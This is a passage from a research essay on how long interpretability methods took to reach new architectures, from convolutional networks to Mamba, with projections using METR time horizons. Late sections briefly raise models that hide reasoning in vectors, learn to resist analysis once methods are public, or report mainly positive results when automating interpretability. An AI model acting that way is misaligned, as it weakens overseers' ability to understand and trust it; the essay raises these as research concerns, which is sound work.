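The weights gₑ also come from the router. Barez and colleagues described how this complicates activation patching. Suppose a researcher replaces an activation in layer 10. The changed vector reaches the router in layer 20, which may now pick different experts. The output reflects both the information in the patched activation and the switch to different weights, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Researchers could hold the routing fixed, as attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, but then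 the analysis would leave out the router's contribution.

The number of possible paths also makes circuits harder to find. Some models have 256 or more experts in a layer, and a router that picks 8 of 256 can choose from about 400 trillion combinations in that layer alone. Unlike Mamba, mixtures of experts are already common in leading models, so this is a current problem.

Diffusion language models begin with a masked or scrambled text and fill in several positions at a time over many steps. They may use an ordinary transformer for each step, so they can still have attention heads and a residual stream. But they lack the single next token whose score most circuit studies try to explain. In the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues could use one measure throughout, the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" at the end of the sentence. A diffusion model might settle on the name early,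 late or after revising another word, so a researcher has to decide which step and which position to explain. Barez and colleagues noted that studies of these models' attention patterns and internal representations had begun, but that a mechanistic understanding was lacking.

Some models reason in hidden vectors instead of words. Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta presented in December 2024, feeds the model's last hidden vector back in as the next input without first turning it into a token. Since the model is still a transformer, researchers can patch these vectors or, as Hao and colleagues did, pass them through the output matrix to see which words score highest. But training doesn't require such a vector to stand for any word, so the list of words may describe its contents poorly.

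Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, was analyzed without any delay: the Arc Institute and its collaborators released it in February 2025 with a sparse autoencoder analysis done with the interpretability company Goodfire. The analysis found features for biological structures such as the boundaries of coding regions. Evo 2 is mainly convolutional but contains some attention layers, so it is a less clean test than Mamba, and Paulo and colleagues had left an earlier model of the same family out of their study. Sparse autoencoders are also among the easiest tools to transfer, because they need only activation vectors. Interpreting the DNA features was probably harder, though biologists' existing genome annotations helped.

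### How much the short delays prove

Counted from December 2023, Mamba reached the early milestones much faster than the transformer had:

| Milestone | Work on Mamba | Months |
|---|---|---|
| First inspection tool | Ali and colleagues | 3 |
| First causal test | Sharma and colleagues; Paulo and colleagues | 4 |
| First worked-out circuit | Ensign and Garriga-Alonso | at most 12 |
| First method run on a production model | No clear case | – |
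| First shared toolkit | MambaLens, a library for Mamba | at most 33 |

Counting from Mamba makes these lags look shorter. Mamba belongs to a line of state-space layers that began in 2021, and counting from then would add about two years to each figure. The transformer's count, by contrast, starts with the first paper on the design.

The test is also limited because neither Mamba nor any other design described here has displaced the transformer, and displacement is what made the earlier delays matter. Companies have, however, released hybrids of Mamba and the transformer, such as Jamba. Most of the studies used open models with between 70 million and 3 billion parameters, and the largest had about 7 billion. These methods may not work on larger models. The same uncertainty applied to sparse autoencoders until the work on Claude 3 Sonnet.

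Building tools that others can rely on also takes much longer than publishing a first paper. In September 2026, 33 months after Mamba's publication, Nagaraj and colleagues had to train their own sparse autoencoder because they couldn't find a robust public one for the middle layers of Mamba-130m. Researchers working on Gemma 2 had been able to use Gemma Scope since August 2024.

Most of the methods that transferred quickly focus on the parts of Mamba that most resemble a transformer, either by analyzing the residual stream or by treating the recurrence as attention. Mamba's recurrent state is less well understood. Barez and colleagues listed questions that research on transformers had not addressed: how recurrent models store and update information in the state, whether the state holds features in superposition, and how to trace a cause through a long series of updates.

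## What set the pace: people, models, theory, tools or demand

The time taken to reach the five milestones varied widely across the four architectures. Each count in the table starts from the month in its column heading. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for work that could qualify under the loosest definition of the milestone, and the second is for a candidate that fits a stricter one.

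| Milestone | Convolutional networks (December 2012) | Language transformers (June 2017) | Vision transformers (October 2020) | Mamba (December 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First inspection tool | 11 | about 17; 22 | 0; 24 | 3 |
| First causal test | 11; at most 52 | 23; 34 | 10; 26 | 4 |
| First worked-out circuit | 87; 97 | 54; 65 | 51 to 62; 66 | at most 12 |
| First method run on a production model | 11 | 22; 83 | 26 | no clear case |
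| First shared toolkit | 42; 63 | 22; 55 to 66 | about 41; 54 | at most 33 |

The column for convolutional networks starts with AlexNet, not the 1989 design. For language transformers, the stricter entries are the sparse autoencoder work on Claude 3 Sonnet for a production model and TransformerLens, released in 2022, for a toolkit.

Similarity to the previous architecture explains little of this. A vision transformer is nearly the same network as a language transformer, while Mamba has no attention heads. Yet circuits took at least 51 months to appear for vision transformers and at most 12 for Mamba.

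Timing explains part of the difference. Conmy and colleagues published their automated circuit search 30 months after the vision transformer but eight months before Mamba, so researchers studying Mamba had the method from the start. Researchers studying vision transformers took another three years to produce their own version.

For two of the architectures, there is enough information to split the circuit delay into the time before the work started and the time it took. The curve project began in mid-2018 and led to published circuits 21 months later. Elhage and colleagues described about a year of work before December 2021. That gives

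convolutional networks: 66 months of waiting + 21 of work = 87

language transformers: 42 months of waiting + 12 of work = 54

In both cases, more than three-quarters of the delay passed before the successful project began. The starting dates are rough and leave out failed or unpublished attempts, but explaining the delay still mainly means explaining why the work began when it did.

### People

If a shortage of researchers caused the delays, they should have shrunk as the field grew, and the broad trend is consistent with this. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed papers on explainable AI and included only 5 from 2014 and 3 from 2015, with a steady rise from 2016, though some earlier work may have used other terms. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted 90 papers on interpretability and analysis in 2020 and 160 in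 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) found 2,009 papers on the interpretability of language models and related methods from about a decade of research.

The total number of researchers does not explain the circuits well. The 90 papers of 2020 included no worked-out transformer circuit, and a year later a group with four core researchers had one. Elhage and colleagues credited the framework to conversations and experiments among Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, with other staff contributing ideas, software and computing. They thought their work differed from earlier studies of attention heads mainly in its goal, which was to explain the computation from end to end rather than to describe attention patterns. So in 2020 many people were studying transformers, but very few were trying to do this.

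Olah had brought the approach over from work on images. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts how researchers involved in the original circuits series at OpenAI later moved to Anthropic and turned to language. The move seems to have caused little delay, since the framework came out eight months after the series ended. But it took some of the most experienced circuit researchers away from images just as vision transformers were starting to spread.

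The best explanation for the slow progress on vision transformers may be that the people who understood vision models best were largely separate from the people who knew how to look for circuits. Joseph described the vision researchers' side of this gap in *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*. After a summer spent on sparse autoencoders for vision models, she joined FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. FAIR was known for its work on images and video and had its own interpretability research, but she found its researchers mostly unfamiliar with mechanistic interpretability.

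A few people also worked on more than one of the architectures in the table. David Bau led *Network Dissection* on convolutional networks, then worked on tracing facts in GPT-2 XL and later in Mamba. Olah led the circuit work on both InceptionV1 and transformers. Nanda helped develop the transformer circuits framework, co-released TransformerLens, and worked with Joseph on an early framework for circuits in vision transformers. Interpretability work on Mamba needed few specialists because people who already knew the methods could apply them.

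Research communities were more divided in language. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, language researchers were publishing detailed studies of neural networks' internals by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and ACL gave interpretability its own track in 2020. The mechanistic interpretability community developed separately. Many of its members came from outside language research or even outside machine learning, drawn by arguments that language models posed an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many language researchers didn't know the community existed.

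Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that circuit analysis was new in computer vision, where interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, but continued existing work in language. For example, Nanda's popular 2022 guide to the field attributed activation patching to Meng and colleagues, although Vig and colleagues and Atticus Geiger and colleagues had applied it to neural networks in 2020. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the resulting dispute, in which language researchers complained that newcomers were rediscovering established methods, and the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave.

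This division plausibly slowed the work, but the dates don't show by how much. Meng and colleagues built on Vig and colleagues' method within 22 months, so at least one important technique crossed over fairly quickly. Separation may also have helped in one respect, because a group that didn't share the existing field's habits was freer to choose a different goal.

Training programmes can't account for the first transformer circuits. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, started only in 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key route into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. Joseph's work on vision models, for example, came out of it. But no available count shows how many later results depended on its graduates.

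Headcounts for the wider field also suggest that some of its growth followed successful research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists ten organisations whose main category is interpretability, with 122 full-time-equivalent researchers in total. All ten were founded in 2021 or later, six of them in 2024, after Bricken and colleagues had published their results with sparse autoencoders. The figures are rough guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and they leave out most university language researchers and Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which the analysis counts under another heading.

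### Access to models and computing

Researchers can't examine a network's activations without access to the model. If access were the main constraint, the milestones should have followed soon after developers released the weights, as the early ones did. Google made BERT's weights public in autumn 2018, and two detailed studies of its internals came out by the following June.

Finding circuits took much longer. OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, that November. Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit in the smallest version 45 months after its release. Meng and colleagues published their work on the largest version 27 months after its release. The weights did not change in those months, so something other than access to the models must have held the work back.

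Vision transformers are an even stronger case against this explanation. Google had released pretrained vision transformers by the end of 2020, and in January 2021 OpenAI released a version of CLIP based on one. Anyone with modest equipment could therefore have started searching these models for circuits about four years before the first undisputed example appeared.

Joseph and colleagues listed limited access to pretrained weights among the reasons vision lagged behind. The weights in short supply seem to have been mainly those of trained sparse autoencoders, since the image models in their toolkit came from the public collections timm, OpenCLIP and Hugging Face. Interpretability researchers have to train sparse autoencoders themselves, so the shortage is partly a result of the delay.

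Closed models were a more serious obstacle to work on the strongest systems. In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an online service that returned the model's outputs, but kept its weights private. Elhage and colleagues wrote that access to models, including large ones, had enabled all their interpretability research, and that most of Anthropic's technical staff had helped build the systems used to train those models. Their paper described circuits in models with at most two layers, which a university group could have trained. But experiments on large models had shaped their framework, and outsiders couldn't repeat those experiments.

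Access to the model mattered most for the production milestone. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus could train a near-copy of the leading image classifier themselves. In 2024, only Anthropic, or someone it gave access to, could train a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet. Unlike the other rows of the table, this one therefore depends on what companies choose to study or release.

Two public projects reduced the problem. In 2023, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia, a family of models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. It included snapshots saved throughout training, so outsiders could study how circuits form, as Olsson and colleagues had done with Anthropic's own models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), described in 2024, hosts large open models on shared computers. Researchers write experiments with the NNsight library, including any changes to a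 model's activations, and NDIF runs them remotely. This helps people who can't afford the hardware, but it doesn't give them access to models whose weights are private.

Sparse autoencoders made computing a larger expense. The ones Joseph and colleagues released turn vectors of 768 numbers into 49,152 features. With two directions per feature, a single autoencoder has about

2 × 768 × 49,152 ≈ 75 million weights

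One for each of the model's 12 layers makes about 906 million, roughly ten times as many as the image model itself has.

Cross-layer transcoders, the basis of attribution graphs, need still more weights because each feature can write to its own layer and every later one. With L layers, F features per layer and vectors of length d, the totals are

separate transcoders: 2·L·F·d

cross-layer transcoder: F·d·(L + L(L + 1)/2)

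For 12 layers, the second total is 3.75 times the first, and for 60 layers it is almost 16 times. The compute needed for training also depends on the amount of data and on how efficiently the software handles inactive features. Google DeepMind said Gemma Scope used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B.

These costs limit who can study large models, but they don't seem to have delayed the method much. Cunningham and colleagues showed that it worked on a model with 70 million parameters, and it was applied to Claude 3 Sonnet only seven months after Bricken and colleagues used it on a one-layer transformer.

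Computing costs do not explain the delay in vision either. Joseph and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a single pass through ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images. At 50 positions per image, that gave about 64 million vectors, less than 1% of the 8 billion that Bricken and colleagues used. Video may be different, because Joseph and colleagues named high computing costs as one reason for the lack of mechanistic work on video models.

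### Theory

Researchers didn't have to wait for new mathematics to describe the first transformer circuits. Elhage and colleagues said that most of their mathematical observations were not new. Dong and colleagues had derived the same sum over paths while studying what attention networks can express. Shazeer and colleagues had written attention in an equivalent form, and Cordonnier and colleagues had explored its equivalence to convolution in detail. Path expansion only requires multiplying out brackets, and the 2017 transformer paper had already defined the attention matrices involved.

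Someone still had to see that the algebra could explain a model's behaviour. Dong and colleagues had the same formula but were asking a different question. The missing step was a new use for known results, so the explanation based on theory is hard to separate from the one based on people.

For MLP layers, the algebra was well ahead of what anyone could explain. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues could write the input to the neurons at position i, before their activation function, as

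aᵢ = W_I·W_E·tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ·(W_I·W_OVʰ·W_E)·tⱼ

The MLP layer reads the residual stream through the matrix W_I. The first term gives the direct effect of the current token on each neuron, and the second gives the effect of tokens that the attention heads read. Another matrix product gives each neuron's effect on the scores for the next token. The researchers could therefore calculate what activated a neuron and how that neuron affected the output.

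The researchers still couldn't say what most neurons represented. The main exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to sets of short phrases with similar meanings.

Dictionary learning provided an alternative to interpreting single neurons, and it was much older than the transformer. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to sparse coding research, including work by Olshausen and Field in 1996. Saphra and Wiegreffe list papers from 2018 onwards that applied related ideas to language. Yun and colleagues used dictionary learning on BERT in March 2021, but Cunningham and colleagues did not publish their results with sparse autoencoders until 30 months later.

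Between those two papers, *Toy Models of Superposition* showed why a network might store more features than it has dimensions. That gave researchers a reason to expect dictionary learning to work and to spend computing time on it. Theory probably affected the pace in this way, though it wasn't strictly necessary, since Yun and colleagues had already found interpretable features without the toy model. Their method might also have spread sooner if more people had been looking for a replacement for neurons as the unit of analysis.

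Olah and colleagues described superposition in InceptionV1, a convolutional network, in 2020, when both the network's weights and the basic mathematics of sparse coding were already available. Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the network only in 2024, after others had shown that the method worked on language models. That success seems to explain the timing, since neither a change of architecture nor a lack of mathematics can account for the four-year gap.

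In *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, Joseph wondered how much of the work on circuits and sparse autoencoders was rederiving results from earlier research on causal inference and disentanglement (separating the independent factors behind data). She expected the conclusions to differ, because the earlier research had not focused on controlling or auditing models.

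### Tools

Ordinary machine-learning software runs a network from input to output and discards most of the intermediate values, called activations. To study them, researchers attach short pieces of code, called hooks, to chosen points in the network. A hook can save an activation or replace it with another during the run, which is all that activation patching requires. Writing hooks for one model is fairly easy, but making them work the same way across many models, some spread over several machines, is much harder.

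Elhage and colleagues called Garcon, an internal Anthropic library, the crucial piece of software behind their work. It gives access to the activations and weights of models of any size. Elhage and Olsson also built an internal website on top of it, where researchers could edit a text and watch the activations change. They said the website had been very important to their thinking. Anthropic described Garcon in an article, but the library it released alongside the framework was PySvelte, which produces interactive diagrams.

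After leaving Anthropic, Nanda released TransformerLens, which drew heavily on Garcon's design and worked with public models such as GPT-2. Wang and colleagues used an early version, then called EasyTransformer, to trace the indirect-object circuit. The first transformer circuits had come from Anthropic, which had good private tools, and the first circuit for a natural behaviour in a public model came soon after outsiders had similar ones. This timing is some of the best evidence that tools affected the pace.

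The sequence was similar for convolutional networks. Google released Lucid in March 2018, and the curve project began around the middle of that year. But Olah worked on both, so the timing may show only that people build tools for research they already plan to do.

Joseph and colleagues claimed that a lack of tools had partly held back interpretability research on vision. Language researchers had TransformerLens for circuits, CircuitsVis for diagrams, SAELens for training sparse autoencoders, and NNsight for changing activations. Vision had no comparable set until Prisma, and most of the circuit work on vision transformers came after Prisma's first version. It is reasonable to claim a partial effect, since without shared tools separate groups would have had to write the same code.

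However, this doesn't explain why nobody had built the tools. A small group built Prisma, keeping TransformerLens's conventions. In *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, Joseph wrote that it had been her main focus for a few months. Nothing suggests that a similar group couldn't have done the same in 2022, soon after TransformerLens came out. The missing library probably slowed people who had decided to study vision transformers, but its absence looks like a sign that few had.

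### Demand

Researchers may have paid little attention to transformers until the architecture clearly mattered. Naomi Saphra's analysis of papers at ICML 2020, a major machine-learning conference, supports this. It found that more than three times as many papers referred to CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, as to any ACL (computational linguistics) conference, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Much of machine learning still treated image classification as its central problem and language as one application among many.

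The surge of interest in language models came later. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed the keywords of 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences, including ACL and CVPR:

| Year | Papers with "language model" among their keywords | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | under 340 | under 4% |
| 2023 | 944 | 8% |
| 2025 | 3,720 | 19% |

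The count misses papers about BERT or machine translation that don't use the phrase "language model", so it understates earlier interest in transformers. But the sudden rise after 2022 is far too large for these missing papers to explain.

The first transformer circuits were published in December 2021 and November 2022, before the surge, so the surge can't have caused them. A smaller group had started earlier because it expected language models to become important. Elhage and colleagues opened their paper by warning that models such as GPT-3 and Gopher could behave in unexpected and harmful ways, and that people were still discovering new capabilities years after training. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, roughly half a year before their work began. This evidence fits expected importance as an explanation much better than actual popularity.

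An architecture's popularity also does not predict the other columns. Vision transformers became standard within about two years, but circuit analysis of them came later. Mamba never displaced the transformer, yet researchers began analysing it within months. Demand for a model is different from demand for an explanation of it. The arguments about catastrophic risk that brought many people into mechanistic interpretability mostly concerned language models, and there was no equally urgent reason to explain image classifiers.

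Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. They suggest that funding and student interest also led established language researchers to adopt the label "mechanistic". This makes the recent growth in such work hard to interpret, because some of it may be existing research under a new name.

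There is less evidence that model builders were asking for explanations. Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people working on language processing, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Almost all considered interpretability research important, and most agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it. But 31% said it was not important for engineering large language models, a larger share than for any of the other four areas in the survey. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did.

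Interpretability's share of research may not have grown much either. Mosbach and colleagues counted 78% more interpretability papers in 2023 than in 2020, while Khanbayov and Kurban's count of all papers at five conferences rose by 90%. The two studies cover different conferences, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that much of the increase in interpretability papers came from the growth of AI research as a whole.

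### What four architectures can show

Four architectures are too few to separate five explanations, particularly since most of the possible causes grew together. Between 2020 and 2024, the field gained researchers, open models, libraries, grants and public attention, any of which could shorten the delay for a later architecture. Researchers could also study Mamba with methods that had taken years to invent, so its delay would probably have been shorter even if nothing else had improved.

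Cases in which one possible cause was already in place are more informative. GPT-2 small and the vision transformers had public weights for years before anyone published circuits in them, so access was probably not the bottleneck for that milestone. The algebra for path expansion existed before anyone used it to explain behaviour. Researchers analysed Mamba quickly even though it had not become dominant. The explanation that best fits these cases is that progress depended on a few people who wanted to trace computations, had the experience to try, and chose a particular architecture. For closed production models, they also needed the owner's permission.

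Researchers' decisions about what to work on don't fully explain the pace, because almost any discovery depends on somebody capable deciding to work on it. A fuller explanation would include why they didn't start sooner. For the transformer framework, there are at least three plausible reasons: Olah's group was still finishing its work on InceptionV1, GPT-3 had only just made language models seem urgent, and joining Anthropic gave the researchers direct access to large ones. All three circumstances changed within about a year, so the dates can't show which mattered most.

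The work on convolutional networks may also have been a necessary step toward interpreting transformers. Elhage and colleagues had to rethink the circuits approach for transformers, but they kept its aim of explaining a network through its weights, and Olah had already done this once. The first transformer circuits came only 21 months after the first convolutional ones. If the earlier experience was essential, part of the 54-month delay had nothing to do with transformers, and putting more people on them in 2018 might have achieved little because nobody yet had a worked example to copy. But a larger group might have found induction heads without the earlier work on InceptionV1. No such group existed, so the question can't be settled from the record.

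Each cell in the table also depends on one or two projects. If the disputed method by Rajaram and colleagues counts, the delay for vision transformer circuits falls from at least 51 months to 42. If a language transformer's circuit has to include MLP layers, the first good candidate is Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition, which makes the delay 67 months instead of 54. Either change is larger than the three-month gap between the lowest figures for language and vision transformers, so that gap isn't evidence that either was easier to interpret.

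## What the delay implies for the next change of architecture

No architecture has yet displaced the transformer, so nobody knows how long its successor will take to interpret. Optimists can point to Mamba, on which researchers ran causal tests within four months of its publication. Their argument has three premises:

1. Researchers can read the weights, activations and gradients of any network that learns by gradient descent, whatever its architecture.
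2. Probing, activation patching and dictionary learning need little more than activations, so they should work on a new design with few changes.
3. Far more people work on interpretability than in 2017.

If this is right, the next delay should last months, not years.

### How far the optimistic argument goes

The premise that a network's numbers can be read is close to true by definition. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its gradient, and the training software has to compute activations to get the gradients. Anyone who can train the network can therefore save its weights, activations and gradients.

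But researchers can read every weight in a neural network and still be unable to explain how it works. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining things such as rotations. One team published an explanation of the networks' algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Large models are much harder to explain. Dario Amodei estimated in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that even a small language model may contain a billion concepts or more. Anthropic, the company he runs, had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which would be at most 3% of that total.

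Potts describes sceptics who go further and argue that faithful explanations become more complex as systems do, until they are useless to people. He answers that researchers should look for better kinds of explanation. He may be right, but that is no reason to expect one soon after the next architecture appears.

The premise about general methods is also true, but probing still needs labelled examples, and patching needs suitable pairs of inputs, which were already hard to make for images. Circuit searches start from a task that a person has defined. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can match the model well on average over such a task but poorly on individual examples, and this weakness would carry over to a new architecture.

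Dictionary learning has to start again for each new model. According to Barez and colleagues, training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU hours, and training one for the largest models is still impractical. Findings about transformers also may not carry over to a new architecture. Sharkey and colleagues point out that almost all mechanistic research covers transformers, so it doesn't separate facts about transformers from facts about neural networks in general. Researchers who study a new architecture will have methods but won't know which results to expect.

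A larger group of researchers can port libraries and train sparse autoencoders faster. But circuits research seems to have depended more on what a few people chose to study than on how many researchers there were, and most of today's researchers have specialised in transformers.

A delay of a few months is therefore plausible for the first inspection tools and causal tests. The case for finding a circuit quickly depends heavily on Mamba, where researchers reused a task and an analysis developed on GPT-2 small. If the next architecture becomes popular because it does something transformers can't, researchers will have no earlier circuit to copy for the behaviour that matters most.

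### How much changes during a delay

Pessimists worry less about how many months the delay lasts than about how much AI systems change during it. If capabilities now advance faster, systems could change as much during a short delay as they used to during a long one.

One way to estimate this uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it expects an AI agent to succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert would need. If the horizon doubles every T months, a delay of d months multiplies it by

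growth = 2^(d/T)

Estimates of the doubling time T have fallen. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 revision, gives the old estimate as seven months, or growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and the new rate as a factor of 10 a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. For a starting point, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

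The table applies these rates to three delays: 4 months (Mamba's first causal test), 12 months (the upper limit for Mamba's first circuit) and 54 months (the transformer's first circuit). The figures in brackets show what a 12-hour horizon would become after each delay.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times (18 hours) | 2 times (24 hours) | 2.2 times (26 hours) |
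| 12 months | 3.3 times (39 hours) | 8 times (96 hours) | 10 times (120 hours) |
| 54 months | 210 times (2,500 hours) | 11,600 times (139,000 hours) | 31,600 times (379,000 hours) |

If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows from a day and a half of work to 12 working days over a 12-month delay. Over a 54-month delay, it would grow to about 70 years of full-time work, which is mainly a reason not to extend the trend that far.

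The arithmetic only partly supports the pessimists. At the old rate, the horizon would double 7.7 times in 54 months. With a doubling time of four months, it would double only three times in 12 months. It would have to double about every seven weeks for a 12-month delay to match the growth over 54 months at the old rate. Faster progress would, however, cancel out a smaller reduction in the delay. If the delay fell from 54 months to 31 and the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow by about the same amount during the delay as before.

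The pessimists have a better argument, which is that systems would be more capable when the delay begins. If a system can do one-minute tasks, three doublings bring it to eight-minute tasks, and it may not matter much if nobody understands it. But a system that starts at 12 hours would, after three doublings, be able to work alone on projects lasting more than two weeks.

### What the time horizon leaves out

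The measurements behind these figures are weak. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, partly because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is 15 months of progress, more than the 12-month delay in the table. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

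Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose with length among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Because some of the earlier growth was easier to achieve, it is risky to compare doublings from different periods, as the calculation above does.

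The tasks are unlike most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objected that software can score all of them, that none involves other agents, and that mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. He also criticised the small and biased sample of people whose completion times set the scale.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the benchmark with figures from inside AI companies. On real research tasks, AI agents reached an 80% success rate only for work of about 9 minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. If these ratios were constant, they would cancel out of the growth factors in the table. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts, which would affect the growth factors.

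The growth rate seems to depend on how reliable the agent has to be. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March 2026, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Since they did better on tasks twice as long, the horizon at these low success rates more than doubled in seven months. Naam's slower growth rate is for 80% success. The seven-month column of the table is probably safer than the others for comparing a delay with changes in capability, but even that rate may be too fast for work that has to be reliable.

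### What could make the delay longer

If a company kept its new architecture secret, its own researchers could start studying it before release and might have no delay. Outside researchers would have to wait until the company published the design and a set of weights, or gave them access.

Competition gives companies a reason to keep a new architecture secret. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR had found most useful, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. The review wasn't about architecture, but the same reasoning would apply to a new architecture that gave its owner an advantage. Outsiders would then have to rely on the company's own account of how well it understood its model,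 and Sharkey and colleagues note that companies publish selectively and often have a financial interest in the results.

Reasoning in hidden vectors could also lengthen the delay. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but designs such as Coconut don't. Losing the text may matter less than it seems, because written reasoning can be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues explain that a model may imitate human explanations instead of describing its own computation. They still recommend using these explanations as a source of hypotheses, which researchers can test by changing activations. Without the text, activation patching would work as before, but researchers would have less idea what to patch. No published milestone shows how many months this would add.

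Barez and colleagues also suggest that capable models might learn to store information in ways that are hard to analyze, particularly once the methods of analysis are public. This is speculation for now. If it happened, it would weaken the optimists' first premise, because the numbers would still be readable but harder to explain.

### AI systems as interpretability researchers

The most promising way to shorten the delay is to have AI systems do the research. Language models already write descriptions of features, and software can search for the connections in a circuit. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues thought this was far from enough. Automated searches found the components that mattered for a chosen task, but people still had to work out what each component did. The researchers wrote that even automating the whole process wouldn't produce satisfactory explanations, because the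 methods available then weren't good enough.

By late 2026, researchers had built agents that choose and apply the tools on their own. In an example from Barez and colleagues, an agent looks for a gender bias that a model doesn't report. It trains a probe to see whether the activations contain information about gender, turns the probe into a steering vector, and then tests whether the model uses that direction. Other systems try to find a circuit and explain what it does.

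Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that current mechanistic tools gave interpretability agents no clear advantage. These tools included the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Agents can also work from behaviour alone, by writing prompts, reading the replies and planning the next test. This would work on a new architecture with almost no delay because it doesn't depend on the model's internals, but for the same reason it can't explain how the model produces that behaviour.

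AI systems will probably do more to bring forward the first causal tests and shared toolkits for a new architecture than the first good explanation. Much of the early work is easy to check, such as whether a hook saves the right activation or a dictionary reconstructs the activations, but deciding whether an explanation is right takes judgment. In AI research generally, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run and serve models, and they struggled with planning experiments and with research judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

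Checking the models' work could become the new bottleneck. Barez and colleagues warn that if one model writes all the descriptions, a systematic error in it will affect every feature. Models may also report mainly positive results. One safeguard the researchers suggest is having people review a random sample, for instance 5%. The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had roughly 12 million working features, so 5% would be 600,000. At one minute each, reviewing them would take one person 10,000 hours, or about five years of work. A much smaller sample could estimate the overall error rate, but it would probably miss rare errors, which might include a wrong description of a deception feature.

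AI assistance also speeds up model development. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the current speed-up to AI use, though with great uncertainty. In informal polls, staff had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence.

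Suppose AI makes capability research a times faster and interpretability research s times faster. The number of doublings during the delay becomes

doublings = (d/s)·(a/T)

With d = 12 and T = 4, there are three doublings if neither capability research nor interpretability speeds up. There are six if only capability research becomes twice as fast, and three if both do. The recent four-month figure may already include some of the speed-up. AI assistance narrows the gap only if it helps interpretability more than everything else, and the evidence on judgment gives little reason to expect that.

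### Architectures built to be interpretable

The delay could also shrink if the next architecture were easier to interpret from the start. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most weights to zero, so each component connects to only a few others. If every unit takes input from 1,000 units in the layer below, tracing one unit's inputs back through three layers gives 1,000³, or a billion, paths. With five inputs per unit, there are 125 paths, which a person could inspect.

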